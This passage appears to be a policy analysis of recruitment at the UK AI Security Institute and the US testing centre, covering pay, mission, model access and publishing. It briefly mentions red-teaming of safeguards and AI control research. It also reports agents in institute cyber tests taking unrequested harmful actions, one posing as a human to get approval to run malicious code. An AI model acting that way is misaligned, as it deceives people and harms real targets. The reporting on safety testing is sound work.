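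Government was the sector respondents were least likely to consider working in. About 31% said they were likely to consider it, compared with 34% for non-profits, 68% for a large company and 75% for academia.

Between 64% and 70% of respondents said that room to grow, good colleagues, interesting technical problems and control over their own research were each extremely important in a job. They rated government below both universities and large companies on all four, and last of all sectors on every one except technical problems. Salary and social impact were each extremely important to about half of respondents. Social impact was the only feature on which they found government somewhat attractive. A public body that recruits on mission alone is therefore advertising something people already credit it with, much as Linos found with the police.

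These answers concern a typical government job in 2019, before the UK institute existed. An institute with strong researchers, unusual models to test and freedom to choose projects would fix most of what the respondents disliked, but the survey can't show whether they would believe that an institute offered these things. Answers also differed by nationality, which may limit whom bodies that require security clearance can hire. American citizens were more willing than foreign graduates to consider government, and they cited social impact more often. Of the foreign graduates working in the United States, 61% listed salary and benefits among their main reasons for choosing their first job, compared with 41% of citizens.

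*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a second CSET survey, which asked AI professionals about projects for the US Department of Defense. Of the 160 people surveyed, 38% felt positive about a Pentagon-funded project, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense*. The biggest attraction was cutting-edge research on hard problems, although some respondents mentioned patriotism. But people can work on a Pentagon contract while keeping a company salary, so these results don't show whether respondents would accept government pay.

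Intentions can also change quickly. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, describes a survey of young scientists in the United States in which the share likely to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44% within six months. The share likely to stay in the country fell from 93% to 72%, with a larger drop among foreigners. The survey wasn't specific to AI, and many people who say they will emigrate never do. Still, changes this large make a 2019 survey a weak guide to who would join a public body now. They also suggest that a British or European body could find willing American candidates at short notice.

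### What researchers actually chose

CSET's respondents described both an ideal future job and their actual first choice after the PhD. Location was a secondary concern in the ideal job, but 63% named it among the main reasons for their first choice. Social impact seemed to matter less in the actual choice than in the imagined one. A public body that has one office and relies on its mission to attract researchers should worry about both differences.

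Similarly, 31% of respondents would consider a government job, but far fewer had one. Just over half worked in academia and 38% in the private sector, which leaves roughly one in ten for government, non-profits and everything else.

Quartz traced 1,126 people who had graduated from the top 20 American AI PhD programmes since 2014 and joined listed companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, had hired 290 of them, or about a quarter. The count leaves out universities, governments and unlisted companies, so it can't show what share of graduates chose public service. But a change in publishing policy at Alphabet alone could affect a large part of this group.

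In a preliminary calculation, Stern also found that biologists who generally attracted higher offers were somewhat more likely to accept a job that let them publish (a correlation of 0.24). This doesn't establish that they cared more about publishing, because better scientists may have had more such jobs to choose from.

Records of where people work also don't distinguish researchers who refused a government offer from those who never received one. Fewer than one in five of CSET's respondents had ever heard from a government recruiter, while most had heard from a company or a university. Aiken and colleagues do not claim that more recruiting would raise interest, but a public body could test this cheaply by contacting a few hundred suitable researchers with a specific job and salary, then recording how many apply and how many accept.

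## How the UK AI Security Institute hired its researchers, 2023 to 2026

The UK institute says its team is the largest in any government working on AI capabilities and risks, and it built that team at the salaries set out earlier. Its hiring record is the best evidence so far on whether attractions other than salary work in actual hiring, as opposed to surveys and experiments. Most of that record comes from the institute's own progress reports and job adverts, which it wrote partly to attract recruits, so the record covers people who joined much better than people who turned down offers or resigned.

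### From one researcher to about a hundred

When Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the taskforce in June 2023, its parent department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join and had three years' experience in the field. Hogarth decided to track progress by adding up the team's years of frontier AI experience. After 11 weeks the total was more than 50 years, according to the taskforce's first progress report that September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The second report, on 30 October, put it at 150 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

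This measure rises quickly when a few senior people join. A total of 150 years could mean 15 people with ten years each, or 50 people with three. It also doesn't distinguish a full-time employee from a professor who comes in one day a week.

In May 2024, Hogarth reported over 30 technical researchers in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Its August 2025 job advert, *Research Director* (2025), mentions a technical team of 100, so the institute added about 70 technical staff in 15 months.

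Published figures show little growth after that. In March 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* put the number of technical experts at roughly 100, and in November the AI Security Institute's *About* page gave it as "100+". The Indian Express published a figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which probably leaves out the policy and operations teams. Because these numbers are rounded, there could have been ten or twenty more people, but probably not another tripling.

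Short stays could produce this plateau even if recruitment never slowed. An organisation's size settles at the number of people it hires each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. Adding 70 people in 15 months is a rate of 56 a year. At that rate, a body would level off at 112 people if staff stayed for two years on average, or 224 if they stayed for four. The institute's true hiring rate must have been somewhat higher, because some people will have left during those 15 months, and its average stay may be longer than two years. Even so, the main drawback of relying on short terms is that a body soon needs all its recruiting effort just to replace the people who leave.

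### What the government did differently

According to the taskforce's second progress report, the hardest part of building it was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. He also acknowledged that the developers had more prestige and offered better opportunities to learn than the taskforce did.

The taskforce had unusually strong political backing. Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to the science secretary, and the taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, had previously run the prime minister's domestic private office. The prime minister also announced that developers had promised access to their models, which gave the taskforce something to offer recruits. But it was formally part of an ordinary department, with the same Treasury controls as any other. Political backing presumably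 helped most when somebody had to approve an exception. Hogarth wrote in May 2024 that his team had overcome bureaucracy, but he left the details to readers' imagination.

Pay was one exception, because the institute kept its technical posts outside the government's digital pay framework. In 2025 it was willing to pay a research director more than its usual ceiling of £145,000.

The institute also keeps some of its adverts open. On 12 October 2026 its job board had eight listings, at least four of which were general expressions of interest, including one for research directors. An open call suits candidates who are waiting for shares to vest or a thesis to be finished before they move. Other posts have ordinary deadlines, such as a technical programme manager role that closed to applications on 30 August 2026.

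Applicants for technical posts at the AI Security Institute send a CV and a short written statement, then take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Applicants can face up to six tests and interviews, but most of the process concerns the work itself. Even for non-technical posts, the Institute doesn't require the rigid answer formats common in civil service interviews. A researcher from industry would have no reason to know those formats.

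Several senior people kept their other jobs when they joined. Yarin Gal became research director in 2023 while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and Chris Summerfield, another research director, still runs his laboratory there. An academic who keeps a university post has no loss on return, so R is zero in the joining condition. Those who had already chosen academia over industry may also have had no developer's salary to give up. The arrangement gives the institute well-known scientists for part of their time, but it does little to attract people who work full-time at a developer.

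The institute also used secondments. The two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, joined on secondment in 2023, and a 2024 agreement with Canada's AI safety institute was meant to allow staff exchanges. The taskforce also drew on experts who were not on its payroll, through partner organisations. It had 11 partners by October 2023, including the security firm Trail of Bits. Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model, led the firm's work with the taskforce.

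### Nationality, vetting and length of stay

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, which greatly enlarges the pool of candidates. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

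Security vetting partly offsets this advantage. The two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every post needs vetting, but the institute says in its adverts that it strongly prefers people eligible for the lowest level, the counter-terrorist check. Someone who arrives from California planning to stay for two years could therefore be due to leave at about the time they become eligible for sensitive work.

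The required length of stay varies. The institute wanted at least 12 months from its research director in 2025, but at least 24 months, at four or more days a week, from the cyber security researchers in the advert on Tech Nation. Neither advert sets a maximum. Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", but the phrase fits their own plans better than it fits these terms. A minimum stay protects the employer's investment in training but doesn't reassure recruits who worry about getting stuck in government, although in practice they can resign.

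In May 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, where many AI researchers worked, to recruit in the US as well as the UK. In November 2026 its careers page listed London and six other British cities as places to work, but not San Francisco.

### Who came and who left

The first progress report mentions researchers with experience at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and three nonprofit or academic safety groups. It names few of them, and more is known about the technical leaders.

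| Person | Came from | Role | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Research director from 2023 | Former research director |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Joined October 2023, later chief technology officer | Vice-chair |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Research director from April 2024, later chief scientist | Left in 2026 to start a nonprofit |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford | Research director by May 2024 | Still research director |
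| Pawan Mudigonda | Google DeepMind | Research director by November 2026 | Research director |

Irving was the most significant technical recruit from industry. He mentions in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led research teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Leung had led OpenAI's work on governance, and her doctorate was on the same subject, so hiring her doesn't show that the institute could attract people who train models. Mudigonda's background is closer to model training. At DeepMind he was on the team behind AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve algorithms.

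Of the four people named as technical leaders in May 2024, only Summerfield held the same position in November 2026. Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He would start a nonprofit for alignment research and continue to advise the institute, and he called his work there his favourite job so far. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would give up her full-time roles at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". She kept an advisory role in government and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

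People rarely give money as their reason for leaving, so these explanations don't rule it out. Where the two went next is better evidence, because neither joined a developer, which is hard to explain if the pay gap made them leave. Irving's case also fits the survey finding that location matters more in actual job choices than in imagined ones. He might have stayed if the institute had had a working office in San Francisco.

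The directors have come from other backgrounds. In autumn 2025 Ilott was promoted within the department, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, a technology investor and former AI adviser to the prime minister. A public body seems able to replace its director fairly easily if the job doesn't require a frontier AI researcher. Research directors are harder to replace, and Irving used his farewell post to ask suitable people to take over his job.

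### The cost of the conflict rules

Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic stake was probably the largest known financial sacrifice anyone made to work at the institute. Anthropic is now worth about 375 times what it was at the beginning of 2023. If he sold at the earlier valuation, each £10,000 of his stake would now be worth £3.75 million before dilution from shares issued since then. He told the newspaper that he had a mortgage, so the decision wasn't trivial.

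An ordinary regulator can sometimes let an employee keep shares and stay out of decisions about that company. This is difficult for the institute, which tests every leading model with about a hundred technical staff, because someone who couldn't work on Anthropic's models would miss much of the job. But requiring people to sell their shares makes it harder to recruit those with the most recent experience at a developer. Unlike an academic without AI shares, someone who has spent four years at Anthropic may have to give up the future growth of nearly everything they own.

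The taskforce's terms also subject appointees to the government's business appointment rules, which can delay or restrict a former official's next job. This raises the loss on return, R, especially for someone who wants to go back to a company whose models they have tested.

Matt Clifford faced the same conflict in a public post outside the institute. He helped build the taskforce and was vice-chair of its advisory board. In September 2026 he gave up the chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency, because of his job at Anthropic (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). Nobody accused him of impropriety, and both organisations said his two roles had stayed separate. Very few people in Britain understand both government and frontier AI, and the government will sometimes lose one of them because of strict conflict-of-interest rules.

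### Whether hiring still limits the institute

Recruiting was still described as a challenge in May 2026. The clearest sign is that the institute was advertising for a research director in August 2025 and still inviting expressions of interest in October 2026. It may keep such calls open permanently, though, and it did find Mudigonda.

Existing staff are also under strain. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees had gone on sick leave because of stress, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The summary attributed low morale and burnout at the institute to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and to fear of what those models might do. Hiring more staff would ease the schedules but not the fear. A former employee said that believing you work on the world's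 most important problem can lead to a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. If so, the sense of mission that attracts people to the institute may also lead them to leave sooner.

Other evidence suggests that the institute isn't short of candidates. It had no technical vacancies open on 23 November 2026, six weeks after the job board had shown eight listings. It may have filled the posts or paused hiring while a new director settled in. Irving wrote that the institute had "a deep bench of excellent, driven talent", and that government friction had fallen because good results had earned it more freedom. He was trying to attract a successor at the time, so he had reason to be positive.

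What ministers and the Treasury will accept for a civil servant is more likely to limit salaries than the institute's budget, which is £66 million a year. If the average technical employee costs about £130,000 a year including pension, roughly the cost of somebody in the middle of level 5, a hundred of them cost £13 million, or about a fifth of the budget. Giving each another £100,000 a year as an allowance would cost roughly £10 million more, before employer taxes. That would raise a mid-level researcher's pay to £210,000, still below the £260,000 at which Anthropic's alignment post starts, but much closer to it.

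In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is half the £240 million allocation for the four years to 2029/30 in the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. Spread over the same four years, the new money would come to £30 million a year, enough to employ more than 200 mid-level researchers at current rates. The government didn't say in the announcement how much would go on hiring. If the institute can't find enough researchers, it can still spend the money on computing power and outside grants, so its team won't necessarily grow.

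The institute's workload is growing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries and given it the job of publishing proposed international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Both tasks need experienced staff, who will have less time to test models unless the institute hires more of them.

The institute's progress reports of 2023 and May 2024 don't give the number of offers it makes, how many candidates accept, or how long they stay. Without these figures, a team that remains at about 100 could mean that the institute can't find more people, loses them as fast as it finds them, or doesn't want to grow.

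### What one success can prove

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted this in his first report and said it had to be false if society was to manage the technology. The institute is a counterexample, since it has recruited about a hundred technical staff to test frontier models, including a few senior people from leading developers, while paying most of them no more than £145,000.

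The reasons this worked are much harder to establish. The mission, the promised model access, the prime minister's support and the looser hiring rules all arrived within a few months of each other in 2023, so the record can't show what would have happened without any one of them. Some of the taskforce's other advantages would be hard to copy. It could tell recruits that they were building the first team of its kind inside a G7 government, which no later body can offer. It also had a global summit to prepare for and was in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. On a trip to the Bay Area, Hogarth also found that researchers there had been privately urging their contacts to join.

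Comparing the institute with another government's body is of limited help because such bodies differ in several ways at once. The US centre has about $10 million a year, against the institute's £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. If the US centre has more trouble hiring, the cause could be its smaller budget rather than a weaker mission or less freedom to publish.

The number of people on staff is also weak evidence of how many turned down a developer to be there. According to the newspaper account of May 2026, "many" had turned down multimillion-dollar packages, but the account gave no count. If 20 of the 100 had such offers, the institute's pay would have been competitive, or even a rise, for the other 80, and the non-salary draws would have had much less to make up. If 80 had such offers, those draws would be far more powerful than the wage studies suggest.

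Researchers who want to work on AI safety outside a developer can join a nonprofit instead of the government. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He would have been a good recruit for the UK institute. METR, which was one of the taskforce's first partners in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, can hire people like him without a civil service pay scale.

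## What mission, model access and freedom to publish amount to at the UK institute

In November 2026, the AI Security Institute promised recruits "direct influence on how frontier AI is governed", early access to several developers' models and "opportunities to publish" on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. All three promises have substance, but the influence is mostly out of public view, the access is shallower than a company employee's and easier to lose, and the opportunities to publish depend heavily on which team a person joins.

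### Mission

Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the institute, has written the fullest first-person account of the mission's appeal. In his 2024 essay, he gave two reasons for moving. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help buy time by getting companies to coordinate. He also expected to have more effect in work close to policy, where senior technical people were scarcer than in the companies' safety teams. He asked many people for advice, and all but one told him to go.

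Irving also described a "personal relief". Technical safety work at a developer makes models safer, but it also speeds up AI progress overall. He thought the benefits often outweighed that risk, but still found the arguments uncomfortable to live with from day to day. The institute offered him relief from that discomfort, which no developer could match with a raise. Researchers who are comfortable working at a developer don't get this benefit.

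Irving's point about scarcity gets weaker as the institute grows. He wrote that it would be bad if every technical safety researcher worked near policy, and that more of them should do so "on the margin". The first few senior researchers in a government can expect to change what ministers hear, but the fiftieth can expect less influence and may need another reason to join.

When he left DeepMind, he believed he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. By 2026 he had changed his mind, and in *Reflections on AISI* he called that belief "a bad take". He had found far more room for independent research than he expected, because safety teams inside companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies. He attributed the narrowness to what companies are best placed to do, their culture, and some groupthink.

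So Irving joined even though he undervalued the job. Others have presumably turned it down because of the same mistake, which the institute could easily correct by telling candidates about the research. The recruitment experiments also suggest this would help, since messages about the work itself attracted more applicants than messages about public service.

Irving wrote that the institute's work is sometimes good because it happens inside the UK government, and sometimes because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A nonprofit can also offer the second advantage, and he left to start one.

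The influence that only a government can offer is harder to verify. Within days of arriving, Irving was checking the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. He wrote that much of the later influence happened behind the scenes, so outsiders have to take his word for it. One public sign came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Few company employees can claim that their work feeds into a prime minister's testimony.

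OpenAI and Anthropic have also told a Commons committee that they would act on a warning from the institute or the intelligence agencies. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI's representative said the company could halt a model's training or deployment, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw a model if given convincing evidence. Each company would decide for itself what counts as convincing. Both said they can't always switch off a model that another firm is hosting.

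Other staff statements are shorter and just as positive. The Indian Express quoted Xander Davies as saying that developers "actually strengthen their system with us" after his team breaks their safeguards. Ian Hogarth said selling his Anthropic shares was the right choice. The careers page carries endorsements from Irving and Yarin Gal, who have both since given up their posts.

These people all chose to join, and the institute picked the endorsements. Irving's two essays both end by inviting readers to apply. People who declined an offer or left unhappy have less reason to write about it, and the institute has no reason to quote them on its careers page. The former employee who described a sometimes toxic culture shows that some people do leave unhappy. The favourable accounts therefore show that the mission matters a great deal to some good researchers, but not how many.

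Ministers can also change the mission after a researcher has joined. When Rishi Sunak set up the institute, he said it would explore all the risks of AI, from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the government renamed it, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" by the change in focus, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

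For most of the technical staff, Kyle was probably closer to the truth. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, still covers systems that escape human control, the use of AI to manipulate people, and the wider effects of AI on society, so someone who had joined to prevent a catastrophe could carry on. But Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that anyone who had joined to study discrimination, and lost that subject because of a ministerial speech, would resist or put in less effort.

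### Model access

The institute can access unreleased models only with developers' consent, which some were slow to give. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to early testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a Commons committee found the institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

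Access then improved. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reports that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a total of more than 30 by October 2025. Both totals may include models tested only after release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in July 2026 that the institute was getting the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

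To test a model, staff first send it hundreds of automated questions to get a quick measure of what it can do. Specialists then work with it at length, because automated tests often underestimate what a skilled attacker could get from it. In some studies, ordinary volunteers attempt a potentially harmful task with and without AI help, so researchers can measure how much difference the model makes.

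The best example of the UK institute's unusual access is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Researchers who wanted to study Mythos without working for Anthropic had very few other places to do so.

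Mythos also shows that early access matters most when a model never goes on general sale. Anybody can test a model once it is on sale, so pre-release access to an ordinary model mainly gives the institute a head start. The institute doesn't need developers' consent to study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On its home page, the AI Security Institute put recent open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If developers withdrew their cooperation, staff could still do a lot of research a few months late, but they couldn't study closed models kept off general sale.

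In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards as well as access to their models, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. This saves time because a tester who knows how a filter works can go straight to its likely weak points.

However, staff don't learn how the leading models are trained. Irving also said that research is still easiest to do inside a company if it needs reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the outputs one wants) at the scale developers use, or "full whitebox access" to the most capable models, which means being able to inspect and change their internal workings.

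| | At the UK institute | At one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Several developers', when they agree | The employer's own |
| How the models are trained | Developers don't tell staff | Open to at least some staff |
| Training experiments at full scale | Very difficult | Possible |
| Full view of a leading model's internals | Very difficult | Possible |
| Comparing rivals' unreleased models | Possible | Very difficult |

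How much model access attracts a researcher to the institute depends on their speciality. Researchers who break safeguards can attack several companies' defences there instead of one. But anyone who wants to test whether a new training method makes the best models more honest would have worse access than at an AI company, which is a reason not to join.

Some researchers can work around the lack of internal access. When the institute began to study AI control, which means keeping a model from causing harm even if it tries to, no developer had such defences, so one group of staff simulated them and another attacked the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems for this purpose, so the institute's early work addressed the right problem.

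### Losing access in September 2026

Until September 2026, the risk of a recruit losing access was mostly theoretical. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release tests. The institute later wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

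On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned 17 days later. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. By 12 October the institute's staff were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

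Seventeen days is about 2% of a two-year term, so staff lost little working time to the interruption itself. The way it happened is more worrying, because access to several developers protects a recruit less if the White House can withdraw it all at once. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a one-in-five chance of cutting the institute off in a given year, and decided independently, both would do so in the same year 4% of the time. If the White House decided for both, with the same one-in-five chance, the figure would be 20%.

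Narayan was very confident that testing would continue, but he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long an outcome like the new arrangement will last. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* notes that he credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping to secure the arrangement. Researchers deciding whether to give up several hundred thousand pounds a year might prefer that a contract guarantee it.

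### Freedom to publish

The institute publishes much more than a typical security agency. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude and OpenAI's o1. Its large study of how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science*. It has also released dozens of its model tests and Inspect, its software for running model tests. Other governments and some leading developers use Inspect.

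The institute also withholds a good deal of its work. It states in its research agenda that it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and objectives, and it leaves out details of its work on dual-use science, where a model that helps a legitimate chemist or biologist could also help someone make a weapon. Ilott and Leung wrote that test results often contain sensitive material. The institute shares much of its private research only with certain government agencies and companies.

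Secrecy affects a career in the same way whatever the reason for it, even if few recruits will object to keeping instructions for making anthrax out of a journal. One researcher at the institute can study persuasion and publish in *Science*, while a colleague who measures whether models help with pathogens may have little to show a future employer. The median PhD candidate valued freedom to publish at £39,000 a year on a £260,000 salary, but that figure assumed freedom to publish everything. Someone who can publish half their work gets perhaps half that value, and someone on the most sensitive projects might get almost none.

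Developers publish some of the institute's findings in their own documents. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the institute found. The institute gets public credit, but the company chooses the wording, and a mention in a system card helps a researcher less than a paper of their own.

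It is less clear how much say developers have over what the institute itself publishes. In its account of the work with Anthropic and OpenAI, the institute doesn't state whether either company can comment on, delay or block a report. Some restriction seems likely when a company has shared details of its safeguards in confidence. A candidate who cares about publishing should ask about this before accepting an offer, because the answer could matter more than the general policy on the careers page.

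The institute does publish findings that are unwelcome to developers. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in its cybersecurity tests, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken unrequested harmful actions. One agent invented online identities and posed as a human while it sought approval to run malicious code on a live website, according to The Indian Express. The disclosure was also awkward for the institute, because the agents had targeted real people and organisations during its tests.

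Stern's biologists seemed to care more about continuing their own projects than about permission to publish. The institute promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure", within limits set by the government. It chooses its subjects partly by how severe a risk is and partly by ministers' priorities. When Irving was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on, and somebody replied, "What do you think?" He went to the whiteboard and wrote a long list. He was a candidate for research director, so a junior engineer probably wouldn't get quite as much freedom.

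### Whether developers gain influence over their testers

Developers can withdraw access whenever they like, which gives them leverage over a body that is supposed to judge them. If each damaging report carried a 2% chance that the company concerned would stop sharing its models, a team that published ten such reports a year would have a one-in-three chance of losing some access within two years. Its managers may start to soften reports even if no company threatens them or asks them to.

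Individual staff face the same pressure. Many will want to work for a developer after a year or two in government, and a researcher who has embarrassed a company may worry about applying there. The more a public body relies on short terms and good career prospects to recruit, the more of its staff will be in this position.

In September 2025, Hersey reported worries in civil society that OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with testing bodies (*AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*). The government also has commercial reasons to stay friendly with AI companies. On the day it renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. In October 2026, the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for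 developers. That fits a research body with no regulatory powers, but a critic could also read it as caution by a body that needs to stay on good terms with the companies that provide its models.

The August disclosure is the best evidence against the objection. Less than a month later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but American policy explains that decision better than retaliation does. In June the US had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5.1 covered every organisation outside the US. The disclosure had also embarrassed OpenAI, yet OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release in early September.

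Developers also benefit from a tester with a reputation for independence. Experts attack their safeguards before criminals do, and the developers can cite the results in their system cards. A tester known to be lenient would be much less useful for this. But developers' need for a credible tester discourages only leniency that outsiders can detect. Outsiders can't see findings the institute leaves out of a report, and because it withholds some results for good security reasons, an omission made to please a company would look much the same.

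A law would reduce the companies' control over the institute's access to models. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung called the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing a critical step towards "the power and independence" it needed. Two years later it still had no such footing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The committee also wants a separate regulator with power to delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would then supply technical evidence and leave enforcement to the regulator, so its researchers could keep working closely with the companies.

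A British law would do less to counter pressure from Washington. Most developers of the leading models are based in the United States or China, and a company facing contradictory orders from London and the White House would probably obey the White House. A legal duty might also lead companies to hand over only what the law requires and stop volunteering extras such as internal tools. Even so, recruits would have a firmer promise of access than they have now, at least to any model that a company wants to sell in Britain.

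The institute could also rely less on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it should help build a British industry of independent AI testers and do more research on subjects such as verification, which requires less cooperation from developers. This would make the institute harder to pressure and would suit researchers who came for independent work of the kind Irving found, but it would be worse for Davies's team and others who came to break the newest models before anyone else could.

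## The US centre after its independence and publications were cut back

The US government's testing centre at first offered researchers much the same things as the UK institute: a safety mission, early access to models and published reports. Since 2025 the government has rewritten the centre's mission, halted part of its publishing and gone through two directors in about three months, while the pay rules have stayed in place. This case comes closest to showing what happens to a testing body when it has less to offer besides salary, but too much changed at once to isolate the effect.

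The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

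### What the centre offered researchers

The centre's best-known recruit is Paul Christiano, who led alignment work on OpenAI's models and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He became head of AI safety in April 2024. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists four other senior appointments from the same week, two from universities and two from elsewhere in government. Christiano was the only one of the five known for research on frontier models. He came from a nonprofit, so he may have given up much less than someone who leaves unvested shares behind at a developer.

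Developers provided model access voluntarily. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden years, and the centre later reached testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It published some of its results, including the joint reports with the UK institute in late 2024.

In a 2026 advert for a technical post, NIST used "direct-hire authority", a federal exemption for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. It lets the agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. Applicants send a résumé of at most two pages, and NIST can extend the appointment to four years without a new competition.

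Other conditions in the advert are less inviting. Applicants can't qualify on the basis of a degree, so a new PhD has to present their research as a year of specialised experience. Every applicant also has to show experience of "customer service". New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. Their salary may therefore be less secure than that of a recruit to the UK institute.

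The advert covers NIST's pay bands IV and V, roughly the top three of the 15 grades on the main federal scale. The maximum on that scale is a little under $200,000 a year, close to the £145,000 the UK institute pays at level 7. The two bodies therefore pay their best specialists about the same, although the gap with the private sector is probably wider in the US, where developers' salaries tend to be higher than in London.

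### How the offer changed

The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the centre that June and described it as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing and research on commercial AI. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said "innovators will no longer be limited" by the old standards.

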